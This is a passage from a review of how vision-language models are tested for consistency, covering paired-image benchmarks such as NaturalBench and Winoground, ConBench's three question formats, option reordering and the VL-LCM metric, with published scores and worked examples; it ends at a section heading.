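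For each question and type of change, the team computed a consistency score from the original answer and its variants. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 − *H*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of answers and *H* is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread across the options. Identical answers score 1 and answers that all differ score 0. A case counts as consistent but incorrect if the score is at least 0.80 and the model's answer doesn't match the key. The 23,170 cases divide as follows.

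| | What someone without the answer key sees | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | A stable answer | 19,579 | 84.5% |
| Consistent and wrong | A stable answer | 1,213 | 5.2% |
| Inconsistent and correct | A changing answer | 1,577 | 6.8% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | A changing answer | 801 | 3.5% |

About 60% of the wrong answers were consistent, compared with nearly 90% of all cases. The error rate was 5.8% among the consistent cases and 33.7% among the inconsistent ones. Inconsistency is therefore a strong sign of error, but consistency is only modest evidence that an answer is correct. Discarding the inconsistent cases would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would remain. The same limit applies to any metric that works without correct answers, including Gu and colleagues' VL-LCM.

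Consistent errors appeared under nearly every type of change.

| Type of change | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant but plausible text added | 9.65% | 7.83% |
| True background facts added | 5.28% | 9.48% |
| Question reworded | 5.27% | 6.38% |
| Symmetric conditions swapped | 4.41% | 6.27% |
| Wrong options reworded | 3.49% | 5.52% |
| Options reordered | 4.42% | 5.32% |
| Same question, different reasoning prompts | 4.86% | 4.98% |
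| Question translated | 3.98% | 4.31% |
| Option labels replaced | 4.35% | 3.90% |
| Question negated | 6.26% | 0.24% |

Unlike the other changes, negation alters the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost never consistently wrong under negation, while GPT-5.5 was wrong about as often as under the other changes.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors are a stable property of the models, partly because their frequency hardly depends on the threshold. It falls from 7.2% at a threshold of 0.50 to 5.05% at 1.00, with little change from 0.60 onwards. For multiple choice, this follows largely from the scoring. If three of four answers agree and one differs, the score is 0.59, so every threshold from 0.60 upwards requires four identical answers. The models' answers to reordered options are better evidence. In all 136 consistent errors, the models gave the same wrong answer every time,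 so they weren't just always choosing the same letter.

Asking a second model would not catch all of these errors. The team found both models consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 cases that both answered, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Hard questions account for at least some of the excess, since they make errors more likely for both models. Whatever the cause, agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than if they failed independently.

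### Stable errors about images

VLMs make consistent errors too. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models optical illusions and related images and asked opposite questions about each, such as whether two shapes are the same size and whether they are different sizes. GPT-5 gave opposite answers, as consistency requires, in 92.3% of pairs. Both answers were right in 61.2% of pairs and both were wrong in 31.1%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 65%. If errors were independent at that accuracy, GPT-5 would have given opposite answers in only about 55% of pairs. GPT-5 handled the logic of the questions well but often misjudged the images.

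The illusions explain much of this. Sun and colleagues altered the classic pictures so that, for example, two circles that are equal in the original differed in size. GPT-5 got both questions right for 91.7% of the original illusions and 4.5% of the altered ones. It seems to have memorized the textbook answer and given it consistently for pictures where it was false.

Repeated agreement on one question can also mislead. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models solve visual questions without seeing the image, by querying a mid-sized VLM. The VLM answered each query five times, and the language model received one of the answers and the number that agreed with it. One photograph showed a pair of jeans next to a pair of boots. When the query mentioned the jeans first, the VLM answered that they were worn over the boots, with four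 of five answers agreeing. When it mentioned the boots first, the VLM answered that they were worn over the jeans, with all five agreeing. Both answers were wrong, and they contradicted each other. Two language models that received similar conflicting reports identified the conflict, then relied on the later or more consistent reports and chose wrong options.

This happens more often in the benchmark than it normally would, because Nguyen and colleagues kept only questions that the VLM had answered correctly in one to five of eleven attempts. In their wider comparison, accuracy generally rose with consistency, and the agreement count helped the language models on most perception and chart questions. It sometimes hurt on questions about landmarks and other cultural knowledge, where the VLM could be confidently wrong.

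Repeated answers add little evidence when the same mistake causes all of them. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If 14 advisers err independently, they are all wrong about once in 20 million cases. A correlation of 0.2 in the simulation raises this to about once in 2,000, and a correlation of 0.5 to about once in 67. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) discusses checking a model's answer at several stages of one line of reasoning. The stages share most of their text, so a stable answer only means that the reasoning hasn't changed direction.

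Some errors persist no matter how an image's appearance changes. If a VLM misreads a chart's logarithmic axis by a fixed amount, it will make the same error after a tester changes the colours and fonts. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, recommend changing the data instead, so that the correct answer changes by a known amount.

Suppose the true value is *x* and the model reads it as *αx* + *β*. The tester doubles every value in the chart. If the model's first answer was correct, its second should be twice as large, 2*αx* + 2*β*. The model instead reads 2*αx* + *β*, and the mismatch of *β* reveals any fixed offset. Adding 10 to every value reveals any error of scale, because the reading rises by 10*α* instead of 10. Together, the two edits catch every error of this form without an answer key.

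A badly chosen edit can still miss an error. If a model always confuses label A with label B, swapping those two labels in the chart won't reveal the error. Rotating the labels, so that each moves along one place, is more effective when there are at least five. On 150 charts with six labels, Khanbayov and Kurban found that swapping flagged 5.3% of cases and rotating flagged 44%.

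## Paired images and questions with opposite answers

Editing a chart so that its correct answer changes by a known amount can expose errors that would go unnoticed if the answer stayed the same. Paired-image tests apply this idea to photographs by asking one question about two similar images with opposite correct answers. A model that gives the same answer to both, whether by default or because of the question's wording, gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50%, but its joint accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are right, is zero.

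### Earlier paired tests

In the first VQA dataset, a model could often be right by giving the same answer to every question with the same opening words. People wrote the questions while looking at the image, so they mostly asked about things that were there. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, and that "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". The likely answer also varied with the wording. It was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". Answers therefore had to be balanced for each question, because these patterns could remain even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the whole dataset.

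*Yin and Yang* (2015) had already paired images with opposite answers for yes/no questions about clipart, by having people alter a scene until the answer changed. Photographs are harder to alter, so Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original. The workers picked an image for which the question still made sense but the answer was different, and ten other people then answered the question for the new image. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image, often because it would have had to show something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old one.

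Models trained on the original data did worse on the balanced version, VQA v2. The strongest model's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and that of a model that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. The question-only model kept most of its score because VQA v2 still scores each answer separately. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, describes a stricter scoring method for the clipart pairs, which gives a question-only model a score of zero.

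*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs captions as well as images. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that differ only in word order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". A model passes on text if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, and on images if each caption scores higher with its own image. The GroupScore described earlier requires both. Random scores would pass on text 25% of the time, on images 25% of the time, and on both 16.7% of the time.

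The best model of the time had a group score of 14.5%, and people scored 85.5%. The human figure pools the judgments of at least ten crowd workers on each combination of image and caption, so a typical individual would probably score lower. Even so, every model scored below chance, which can happen if a model prefers one image regardless of the caption. Most models scored zero on examples whose two photographs came from the same series, and Thrush and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models always chose the same image or the same caption. Zhu and colleagues found that by 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 69.75% under the same scoring rule.

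### How NaturalBench is built

*NaturalBench* extends the design to questions with definite answers. It starts with Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and with CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well an image and a caption match. The team searched for pairs of photographs that these models confuse. A model confused a pair if it scored either photograph higher with the other's caption than with its own, or either caption higher with the wrong photograph than with the right one. The team kept about 2,000 pairs that both models got wrong. Annotators then discarded about 800 in which one caption could describe both photographs.

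The language model GPT-4 received the two captions without the images and wrote two questions. The answer to one had to be "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and the answer to the other the reverse. Multiple-choice questions followed the same pattern with options A and B. Two annotators then looked at each photograph and chose one of the two candidate answers or "unanswerable". The team kept a question only if both annotators agreed on the correct answer, and otherwise had GPT-4 write another, up to three times. This check removed questions such as "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?", because the answer was "yes" for both photographs. Including items from a second source of images, the English part of the benchmark has 7,600 items in 1,900 groups of four.

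Pairing confusable photographs makes the test far harder. When the team paired Flickr photographs at random, one version of LLaVA-NeXT, a small open VLM, got all four answers right in 86.0% of groups, compared with 15.9% for the confusable pairs. GPT-4o scored 72.5% on the random pairs and 38.3% on the confusable ones. So these models give the same answer for both photographs mostly when the photographs are alike.

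The team emphasises it did not select questions that any particular VLM had failed. But several of the VLMs it tested, including LLaVA-1.5, use a version of CLIP as their image encoder, so they may do badly partly because the search favoured photographs that CLIP cannot tell apart.

### Scoring one group

Suppose one photograph shows a man walking a dog past a parked bicycle, and another shows the same man riding the bicycle past a sitting dog. A vision-language model answers two questions about each photograph, with a separate session for each of the four answers.

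| Question | Photograph 1: walking | Photograph 2: riding |
|---|---|---|
| Is the man walking the dog? | Correct: yes. Model: yes | Correct: no. Model: yes |
| Is the man riding the bicycle? | Correct: no. Model: no | Correct: yes. Model: yes |

The model's ordinary accuracy (Acc) is three out of four. Question accuracy (Q-Acc) is the share of questions that a model gets right for both photographs. Here it is one of two, because the model failed the walking question on the second photograph. Image accuracy (I-Acc) is the share of photographs for which the model gets both questions right, which is also one of two. Group accuracy (G-Acc) requires all four answers to be correct, so this group counts as a failure.

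The single error doesn't make the answers contradictory. A man can ride a bicycle while walking a dog, so both answers about the second photograph could be true. The two answers to the walking question are also compatible, because they concern different photographs. G-Acc therefore measures joint accuracy, not logical consistency.

Some simple strategies would score as follows.

| Strategy | Acc | Q-Acc | I-Acc | G-Acc |
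|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use only the question: "yes" to walking, "no" to riding | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Use only the photograph: "yes" for the first, "no" for the second | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, found that the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a constant "yes" when they placed the question before the image. It scored 50.3% on single NaturalBench items but got no group fully right.

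### The test without images

*NaturalBench* also tested a language model without images. It split each of six older benchmarks, including MMMU, into halves, fine-tuned the text-only model GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers in one half, and tested the model on the other. GPT-3.5 scored well above chance, and on some benchmarks it matched LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned with the images. The answers in these benchmarks follow patterns that a model can learn from text. In MME, for example, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. In MMStar, whose makers had tried to remove questions that a text-only model could answer, "yes" is still three times as common as "no".

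On NaturalBench, GPT-3.5, which received only the questions, did not exceed the 6.25% chance level for G-Acc, with or without fine-tuning. The scoring nearly guarantees this result, since a model that can't see the photographs can change its answer between them only by chance. The control is a good check that the pairs work as intended, but it doesn't measure how much a VLM relies on the photographs it is given.

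Fine-tuning with the photographs raised the G-Acc of LLaVA-1.5 by 9 points and that of GPT-4o by 10. The gain may not all come from better vision, because a model could also learn from the training half that "yes" and "no" are equally common.

### Scores and ordinary errors

The table gives some of the *NaturalBench* scores, with the fourth power of accuracy as the independence baseline for four answers.

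| | Acc | G-Acc | Acc⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |

People outscore o3 by 11 points in accuracy and 37 points in G-Acc. Independent errors at o3's accuracy would produce almost exactly its G-Acc, so the larger gap need not indicate a separate failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also close to this independent-error baseline. GPT-4o scores about five points below its baseline, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scores about eight points below, a shortfall of a third.

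The low group accuracy of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore no evidence of a defect beyond the errors that already lower their accuracy on individual questions. Those errors may still not be independent. Some groups are probably harder than others, which would raise group accuracy above the simple baseline, but a habit of repeating answers would lower it, and the two effects could cancel out. People score slightly above the baseline, as they would if their few mistakes fell mostly on the same hard groups.

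In 2025, one of the strongest models available got about one in seven of these questions wrong, although they are about ordinary photographs and people rarely miss them. This is a substantial weakness in reading images, whatever its effect on consistency.

The results also don't show that relations are the main difficulty. The team labelled every item with the skills it requires and reported scores for each skill. GPT-4o scored 35.3% on orientation (such as whether someone is facing an object), 38.7% on position (such as left, right and below), 39.0% on colour and 40.7% on size. The team labels these figures Q-Acc, but they are probably group scores, because they cluster around GPT-4o's overall G-Acc. Orientation was somewhat harder than colour for most of the other models too, but a model that struggled only with relations would show a much larger gap.

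### Giving both photographs the same answer

In both *NaturalBench* and Winoground, models respond better to a change in the words than to a change in the picture. Q-Acc is lower than I-Acc for all but one of the models in the main *NaturalBench* results. *NaturalBench* attributes this to models often giving the same answer to a question whichever photograph they see. A model that does this always loses the point for Q-Acc but can still earn points for I-Acc, like the question-only strategy above. On Winoground, UNITER, the model with the best text score, chose the right captions in 38% of examples but the right images in only 14%.

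The published scores also show how often each model gave the same answer to a question for both photographs. Each question has two possible answers, and the correct one differs between the photographs, so a model that gives the same answer twice gets exactly one right. The share of questions with repeated answers is therefore 2 × (Acc − Q-Acc). If errors on the two photographs were independent, this share would be 2 × Acc × (1 − Acc).

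| | Q-Acc | I-Acc | Same answer for both photographs | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.6% | 95.0% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 73.4% | 75.0% | 25.4% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 68.8% | 31.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 66.4% | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.6% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 42.9% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B gave the same answer for both photographs on well over half of the questions, about 16 points more than if its errors were independent. For o3, the excess was only 1.5 points. Pairing was designed to detect this tendency to repeat an answer, which is strong in the weakest model and almost absent in the strongest, as the convergence view would predict.

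When LLaVA-1.5-13B gave different answers to the two photographs, both answers were nearly always correct. It got both right on 39.6% of questions and both wrong on only 1.8%, so about 96% of its differing pairs were correct. If its errors on the two photographs were independent, that figure would be 83%. The model usually failed by giving both photographs the same answer.

### Removing answer bias

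A photograph that leaves the answer unchanged may still have changed the probabilities behind it. The *NaturalBench* team tested this with the group-by-group thresholds described earlier, which make a model give each answer twice. GPT-4o's G-Acc rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and that of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 14.4% to 49.7%. (GPT-4o's starting figure is slightly above the 39.6% reported earlier because the team read the answers off the model's probabilities instead of sampling them.)

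Part of the gain is luck, because the adjusted test is easier to pass by guessing. There are six ways to divide four items into two "yes" answers and two "no" answers, and one of them is correct, so the chance level rises from 6.25% to 16.7%. Most of the gain remains after correcting for this. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, GPT-4o's result rose from about 37% to 71%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from about 9% to 40%.

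The adjusted test is in effect Winoground's group score, so only the ranking of the probabilities matters. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.61 for the right photograph and 0.60 for the wrong one passes, as does a model that gives 0.9 and 0.1.

For single questions, the adjustment raised GPT-4o's Q-Acc from 65.0% to 94.0%. Before the adjustment, the model gave the same answer to both photographs on roughly 34% of questions, so in about five out of six of those cases it had assigned "yes" a higher probability for the right photograph. A model that could not distinguish the photographs would do this half the time. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the share is about four in five. On the expression view, this is strong evidence that the models detected the difference between the photographs but the rule for choosing an answer discarded it.

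Since this procedure relies on knowing that the answers alternate, the team also tried two alternatives that do not.

With a single threshold for the whole benchmark, even the value that gave the highest score on the test itself raised GPT-4o's G-Acc only from 40.5% to 40.7%, and no model gained much more than two points. This can happen when different questions need different thresholds. For example, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" might be 0.8 and 0.2 for the two photographs on one question, and −0.2 and −0.8 on another. A threshold of 0.5 corrects the first question and a threshold of −0.5 corrects the second, but no single value corrects both.

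The other alternative estimated each question's own bias by asking the question without the photograph. The team then divided each answer's probability with the photograph by its probability without it, which should cancel the effect of any wording that makes "yes" likely. Several models gained four or five points, but GPT-4o fell to 37.6%.

These results count against the simplest form of the expression view, in which a general preference for "yes" hides a sound ability. A single threshold should have largely removed such a preference. The test is not quite decisive, because the benchmark mixes two question formats. Models tend towards "yes", the first answer, in one format and "B", the second, in the other, so the two formats may need opposite adjustments to the threshold. Separate thresholds might work better.

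A defender of the separation view can accept that the photographs shift the probabilities and still argue that the models use them too little. On this reading, the probability of "yes" depends mostly on other things, such as the wording or the general scene, and only slightly on the detail in question. The model then ranks two photographs correctly when a tester compares their scores, but it can't determine from one photograph whether the statement is true. For someone with a single photograph, the model therefore fails to answer the question, which is more than a poor choice of threshold.

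The debiasing scores fit both accounts. They rule out the claim that these models made no use of the photographs, and they show that no method in the study recovered most of the lost answers without using the pairing.

### Where the question stands in the prompt

Other failures on NaturalBench disappear without any knowledge of the pairs. DeepSeek-VL-7B got all four answers right in only 0.6% of groups when the questions were in Hindi, but in 29.0% when ChatGPT had translated them into English. The photographs were the same, so most of the failure in Hindi had to do with language.

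Group accuracy can also depend on whether the question comes before or after the image. Abhinandan and colleagues found that putting the question first lowered the group accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 35.1% to 27.0%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 27.7% to 10.2%. Of the five open models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B was unaffected. This order might be expected to help, because in most VLMs each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so putting the question first lets the model process the image in light of the question.

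Their explanation is that the question is too far from the answer, with hundreds or thousands of image tokens in between. To test this, they blocked the direct connection between the question tokens and the position where Qwen3-VL-8B produces its answer. With the question last, accuracy on 250 yes/no items fell by 5.6 points. With the question first, accuracy did not fall, while blocking the connection to the image lowered it by 9.6 points. In that order, the model had been answering largely from the image, with little direct use of the question. A blind model has the opposite problem, but both problems lead to wrong answers on paired questions.

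Repeating the image and the question raised Qwen3-VL-8B's group accuracy to 37.4% without any training. This is the kind of evidence the expression view needs, because it shows that removing a specific obstacle, without using the answers, improves accuracy. However, the gain over the usual order, with the question last, is only 2.3 points, so most of the model's failures on NaturalBench have some other cause.

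### Newer models

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models were released in 2025 or earlier. The most recent results, from Abhinandan and colleagues in July 2026, cover only open models of up to 27 billion parameters. When the question comes last, these models score about the same as GPT-4o or lower.

| | Acc | G-Acc | Acc⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 79.6% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.2% | 35.1% | 39.3% |
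| Gemma-3-27B | 73.3% | 22.6% | 28.9% |

All three fall four to six points below the baseline, so small open models still repeat answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. In 2026, Gu and colleagues also used NaturalBench's four pairings for their consistency metric, VL-LCM, but they again tested open models of moderate size.

There are no published NaturalBench scores for the leading models of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. These models score about 90% on MMMU-Pro, but those results can't substitute for NaturalBench scores because the two benchmarks use different questions.

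## The same options asked as multiple choice and as yes or no

NaturalBench changes the photograph and keeps the form of the question, but a tester can also keep the photograph and ask about one fact in several forms. Someone who sees six chairs in a photograph can pick "6" from a list, agree that there are six, deny that there are five, and write the number unprompted by any options. A VLM that relies on the list may only be able to pick "6" from it.

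### One fact in three formats

*Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConBench, a benchmark built for this comparison. It takes 1,000 images and their questions from four older benchmarks, including MMMU. For each image, GPT models wrote two more questions about the same fact, and people reviewed them. Each image therefore has a true/false question, a multiple-choice question and a question with a short open answer. The correct answers are spread evenly over true and false and over the letters A to D, so a model gains no advantage by always giving the same answer. A model earns a point for an image only if it answers all three questions correctly.

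The best of the 14 models, Qwen-VL-Max, earned 37.0% of the points, and GPT-4o earned 35.7%. Accuracy fell as the format became more open. The table gives GPT-4o's results for the three parts of the benchmark, with the product of its three accuracies as the independence baseline.

| | True/false | Multiple choice | Open answer | All three right | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (colour, count, position) | 89.2% | 79.4% | 64.4% | 55.0% | 45.6% |
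| Cognition (calculation, translation, reasoning) | 71.8% | 62.8% | 44.9% | 27.8% | 20.2% |
| Specialist knowledge | 64.7% | 61.7% | 39.7% | 23.3% | 15.8% |

GPT-4o answered correctly in all three formats more often than it would have if its errors were independent, and so did the other 13 models in every part of the benchmark. The low totals are mostly due to the open answers, the hardest of the three formats.

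A model that can produce the right answer unaided should find multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions easier, because they put the answer in front of it. But when GPT-4o's open answer was right, at least one of its other two answers was wrong in 15% of cases on perception, 38% on cognition and 41% on knowledge. These errors are harder to explain by ordinary difficulty. Lenient grading probably accounts for some of them. The grading program accepts an open answer if its spelling similarity to the correct one is above 0.4, so "13" would pass for "15". Others are plain contradictions. In an example from ConBench's *A Free Lunch from Consistency*, a model confirms that someone called David directed the film on a poster, then names Wu Jing when asked who directed it.

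Zhang and colleagues also had each model describe the image, and GPT-4 judged whether the description supported the model's three answers. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy in a format and agreement with the description ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, much as the convergence view predicts. The measure is rough because a description that omits the relevant fact may count as a disagreement.

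Confidence was a poor guide to errors on true/false questions, the narrowest format. Two open models were about equally confident in their correct answers across formats, but they were more confident in wrong true/false answers than in wrong open-ended ones.

### New orders and new options

Changing the order of the options is a milder test. *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage* (Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh, 2026) tested two older models on every possible order of the options in ScienceQA, a set of science questions, some with images. LLaVA averaged 91.5% accuracy and gave the same answer in every order for 89.1% of the questions. The smaller MM-CoT averaged 91.0% accuracy and gave the same answer in every order for 94.1%.

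Most of LLaVA's errors stayed the same when the options were reordered. On questions with two options, it was 92.9% accurate and gave the same answer in both orders 95.4% of the time, compared with the 86.9% expected if its errors had been independent. When its answer did change with the order, it was right about half the time, and these unstable correct answers contributed between five and six points to its overall accuracy. Both models had been trained on ScienceQA, which probably made them more consistent than they would be on unfamiliar questions.

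Random sampling also changes some answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of VLMs that reorders documents and images as well as options, therefore repeats each question in the same order and counts only how many more answers change under a new order. For text-only models, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the preference for certain positions shrinks considerably in larger models, and also when the model is prompted to think step by step.

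Replacing the options lowered accuracy more. In *DARE* (2025), Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić asked each question with three different sets of four options, and gave credit only if the model was right all three times. For the counting questions, the correct option was always the same number in different words, such as "3" or "there are 3". In one set-up, the open model LLaVA-1.6 answered 45.2% of these questions correctly with a single set of options and 11.6% with all three.

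Three independent attempts, each with a 45.2% chance of success, would all succeed about 9% of the time, so LLaVA-1.6 did slightly better than the independence baseline. That baseline is a very weak test here, because a model that had counted the objects would be right with every set or wrong with every set, apart from lucky guesses. On the know-or-guess formula, 45.2% with four options implies that the model knew 27% of the answers, so it should have been right all three times on about 28% of the questions. It managed less than half of that. Much of what looked like counting must have depended on which wrong numbers were offered, as the separation view predicts. Gemini 1.5 Flash came closer to the formula's prediction, with 57.2% on one set and 36.4% on all three, where the formula predicts 44%.

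Other failures in DARE are unrelated to images. The open model Idefics2 scored zero whenever the prompt asked for its answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read, but it did about as well as GPT-4 when it could answer with a letter.

### How VL-LCM combines the two formats

Gu and colleagues compare a model's choice from a list with its yes/no answers about the same options, shown one at a time. They express the requirement as three conditions, where *V* is the image, *T* the text and *a* the answer:

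- *V*, *T* → *a*: given this image and this text, the model gives the answer.
- not *V*, *T* → not *a*: given a different image, it does not.
- *V*, not *T* → not *a*: given a different text, it does not.

The first condition tests sufficiency and the other two test necessity. An ordinary multiple-choice question has only one image, so VL-LCM applies only the first and third conditions and uses the other options as the different texts.

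Let *m*ₖ be the probability that the model picks option *k* from the list, and *y*ₖ the probability that it says yes when option *k* appears alone. The joint yes/no value for option *k* is

*J*ₖ = √(*y*ₖ × the smallest value of 1 − *y*ᵢ among the other options).

The second factor is the model's probability of rejecting the wrong option it favors most. VL-LCM for the whole question is the largest value of √(*m*ₖ × *J*ₖ) over the options.

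Take the photograph with six chairs again, and a model with the following probabilities.

| Option | Picked from the list (*m*) | "Yes" when shown alone (*y*) | Lowest chance of "no" to another option | *J* | √(*m* × *J*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 chairs | .60 | .90 | .20 | .42 | .50 |
| 5 chairs | .25 | .80 | .10 | .28 | .27 |
| 11 chairs | .10 | .20 | .10 | .14 | .12 |
| 2 chairs | .05 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .07 |

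The VL-LCM is .50. The model picks the right option from the list and answers yes when asked about it alone, but it also answers yes to five chairs, which lowers *J* to .42. If its probability of answering yes to five chairs were .10 instead of .80, *J* would be .85 and the VL-LCM would be .71.

If the model's probability of saying yes to five chairs were 1, *J* for six chairs would be zero. The VL-LCM would then be .28, which is the score for five chairs, the wrong answer. The calculation never uses the correct answer, so swapping all the probabilities for five and six chairs in the table would leave the VL-LCM at .50.

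### The version for paired images

All three conditions apply to NaturalBench's paired images. Gu and colleagues keep the benchmark's four yes/no questions and add four questions with two options each: which statement fits the first image, which statement fits the second, which image fits the first statement, and which image fits the second.

Each choice gets its own score. Suppose the model matches the first image to the first statement with probability .8 and to the second with probability .2. When asked about each statement separately for that image, it answers yes to the first with probability .9 and to the second with probability .6. The score is the fourth root of the product of four probabilities: choosing the first statement (.8), not choosing the second (.8), answering yes to the first alone (.9) and answering no to the second alone (.4). This gives .69. As before, the metric computes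 this score for both possible matchings and keeps the larger value, then averages over the four choices.

The team also built a 1,850-item set of this kind, NatConBench, by pairing ConBench questions from the same category whose images have different answers. It is easier than NaturalBench because the images in a pair don't have to look alike. Qwen2-VL-7B got all four yes/no answers right in 48% of groups on NatConBench and 20% on NaturalBench.

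### Accuracy and joint yes/no accuracy

The experiments cover 11 open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the InternVL, Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma families. Besides the two paired sets, the models answered multiple-choice questions from ConBench, MMMU's validation set and NegBench. In NegBench, the model picks which of several statements about present and absent objects fits a photograph from COCO or VOC2007.

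Alongside VL-LCM, the team reports a joint yes/no accuracy, which is the share of questions for which *J* for the correct option exceeds 0.5.

| Model and benchmark | Multiple-choice accuracy | Joint yes/no accuracy | VL-LCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.0, NegBench (COCO) | 93.2% | 54.1% | .56 |
| InternVL-3.0, NegBench (VOC2007) | 95.4% | 70.3% | .69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ConBench | 76.5% | 21.4% | .31 |
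| Gemma-3-12B, ConBench | 70.8% | 46.2% | .54 |
| InternVL-3.5, MMMU | 57.7% | 26.5% | .34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMMU | 54.9% | 22.9% | .40 |

On the COCO part of NegBench, InternVL-3.0 must have picked the right option but failed the joint yes/no test, with the same image and options, on at least 39% of the questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B on ConBench, the figure is at least 55%.

The more accurate models also did not always do better on the joint yes/no test. On ConBench, Qwen3-VL-8B ranked first in accuracy but eighth in joint yes/no accuracy, while Gemma-3-12B ranked seventh in accuracy and first in joint yes/no accuracy. On MMMU, InternVL-3.0 was about five points more accurate than InternVL-2.5 but about five points worse on the joint test. A simple form of the convergence view does not predict these reversals.

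In a few cases, models did better on the yes/no questions than on multiple choice. Qwen-VL-7B-Chat, the oldest Qwen model in the study, scored 23.7% on the VOC2007 multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing among four options, but it passed the joint yes/no test on 61.6% of them. It evidently could tell which statements fit the photographs but failed at choosing from a list, a difference that multiple-choice accuracy alone would not show.

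### Correlations and response types

Across the 11 models, VL-LCM tracked accuracy closely on some benchmarks and loosely on others.

| | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with joint yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NegBench (COCO) | .83 | .81 |
| NegBench (VOC2007) | .92 | .47 |
| ConBench | .55 | .92 |
| MMMU | .54 | .94 |
| NaturalBench | .89 | .93 |
| NatConBench | .84 | .84 |

The correlation of .54 on MMMU fits the claim that accuracy is a poor guide to consistency, but 11 models are too few to settle it. If they were an independent sample, the 95% interval would run from about −.1 to .86, and models from the same family are hardly independent. The high figures in the right-hand column are weaker support than they look, since VL-LCM and the joint accuracy come from the same yes/no answers. The same objection applies to the correlation Gu and colleagues put most weight on, which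 is between .84 and .97 and uses the harmonic mean of the two accuracies.

They also sorted the yes/no responses into three types. A model abstains if it rejects every option, is confident if it accepts exactly one, and is overconfident if it accepts more than one. Models with higher VL-LCM scores were generally overconfident less often and confident more often, while abstention showed no clear trend. Overconfidence was common on ConBench and MMMU. A confident response can still be wrong, as when a model accepts only "5 chairs".

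VL-LCM is meant for new tasks that have no answer key. To check whether this use is safe, the team compared each model's score with the score it would get if only the correct option counted. When a model's VL-LCM on a benchmark was above 0.3, the second score averaged 90.6% of the first, so most of the consistency came from correct answers. The team then kept only the answers with a probability above 0.5 in the list and a *J* above 0.5. When VL-LCM was above 0.3, generally more than 80% of these answers were correct.

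That is useful where a model is otherwise weak. On MMMU, only InternVL-3.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B exceeded 0.3, and they got 55–58% of all the questions right, so 80% on a selected part would be a real gain. On NegBench, many models were more than 80% accurate without selection. The 0.3 mark is also only an observation about these models. A model with no information about the answer, which gave each of four options .25 in the list and .5 when shown alone, would score .35.

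The team also tested three models on MMMU's test set, whose answers are not public. The models ranked in the same order as on the validation set, and the team calls the scores on the two sets reasonably close. InternVL-3.5 went from .34 on the validation set to .38 on the test set, but Qwen3-VL-8B went from .40 to .50, and its score on business questions rose from .23 to .58. A change that large on questions of the same kind suggests that something besides the model's understanding of the material affects the score.

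### Ranking four options and judging each one

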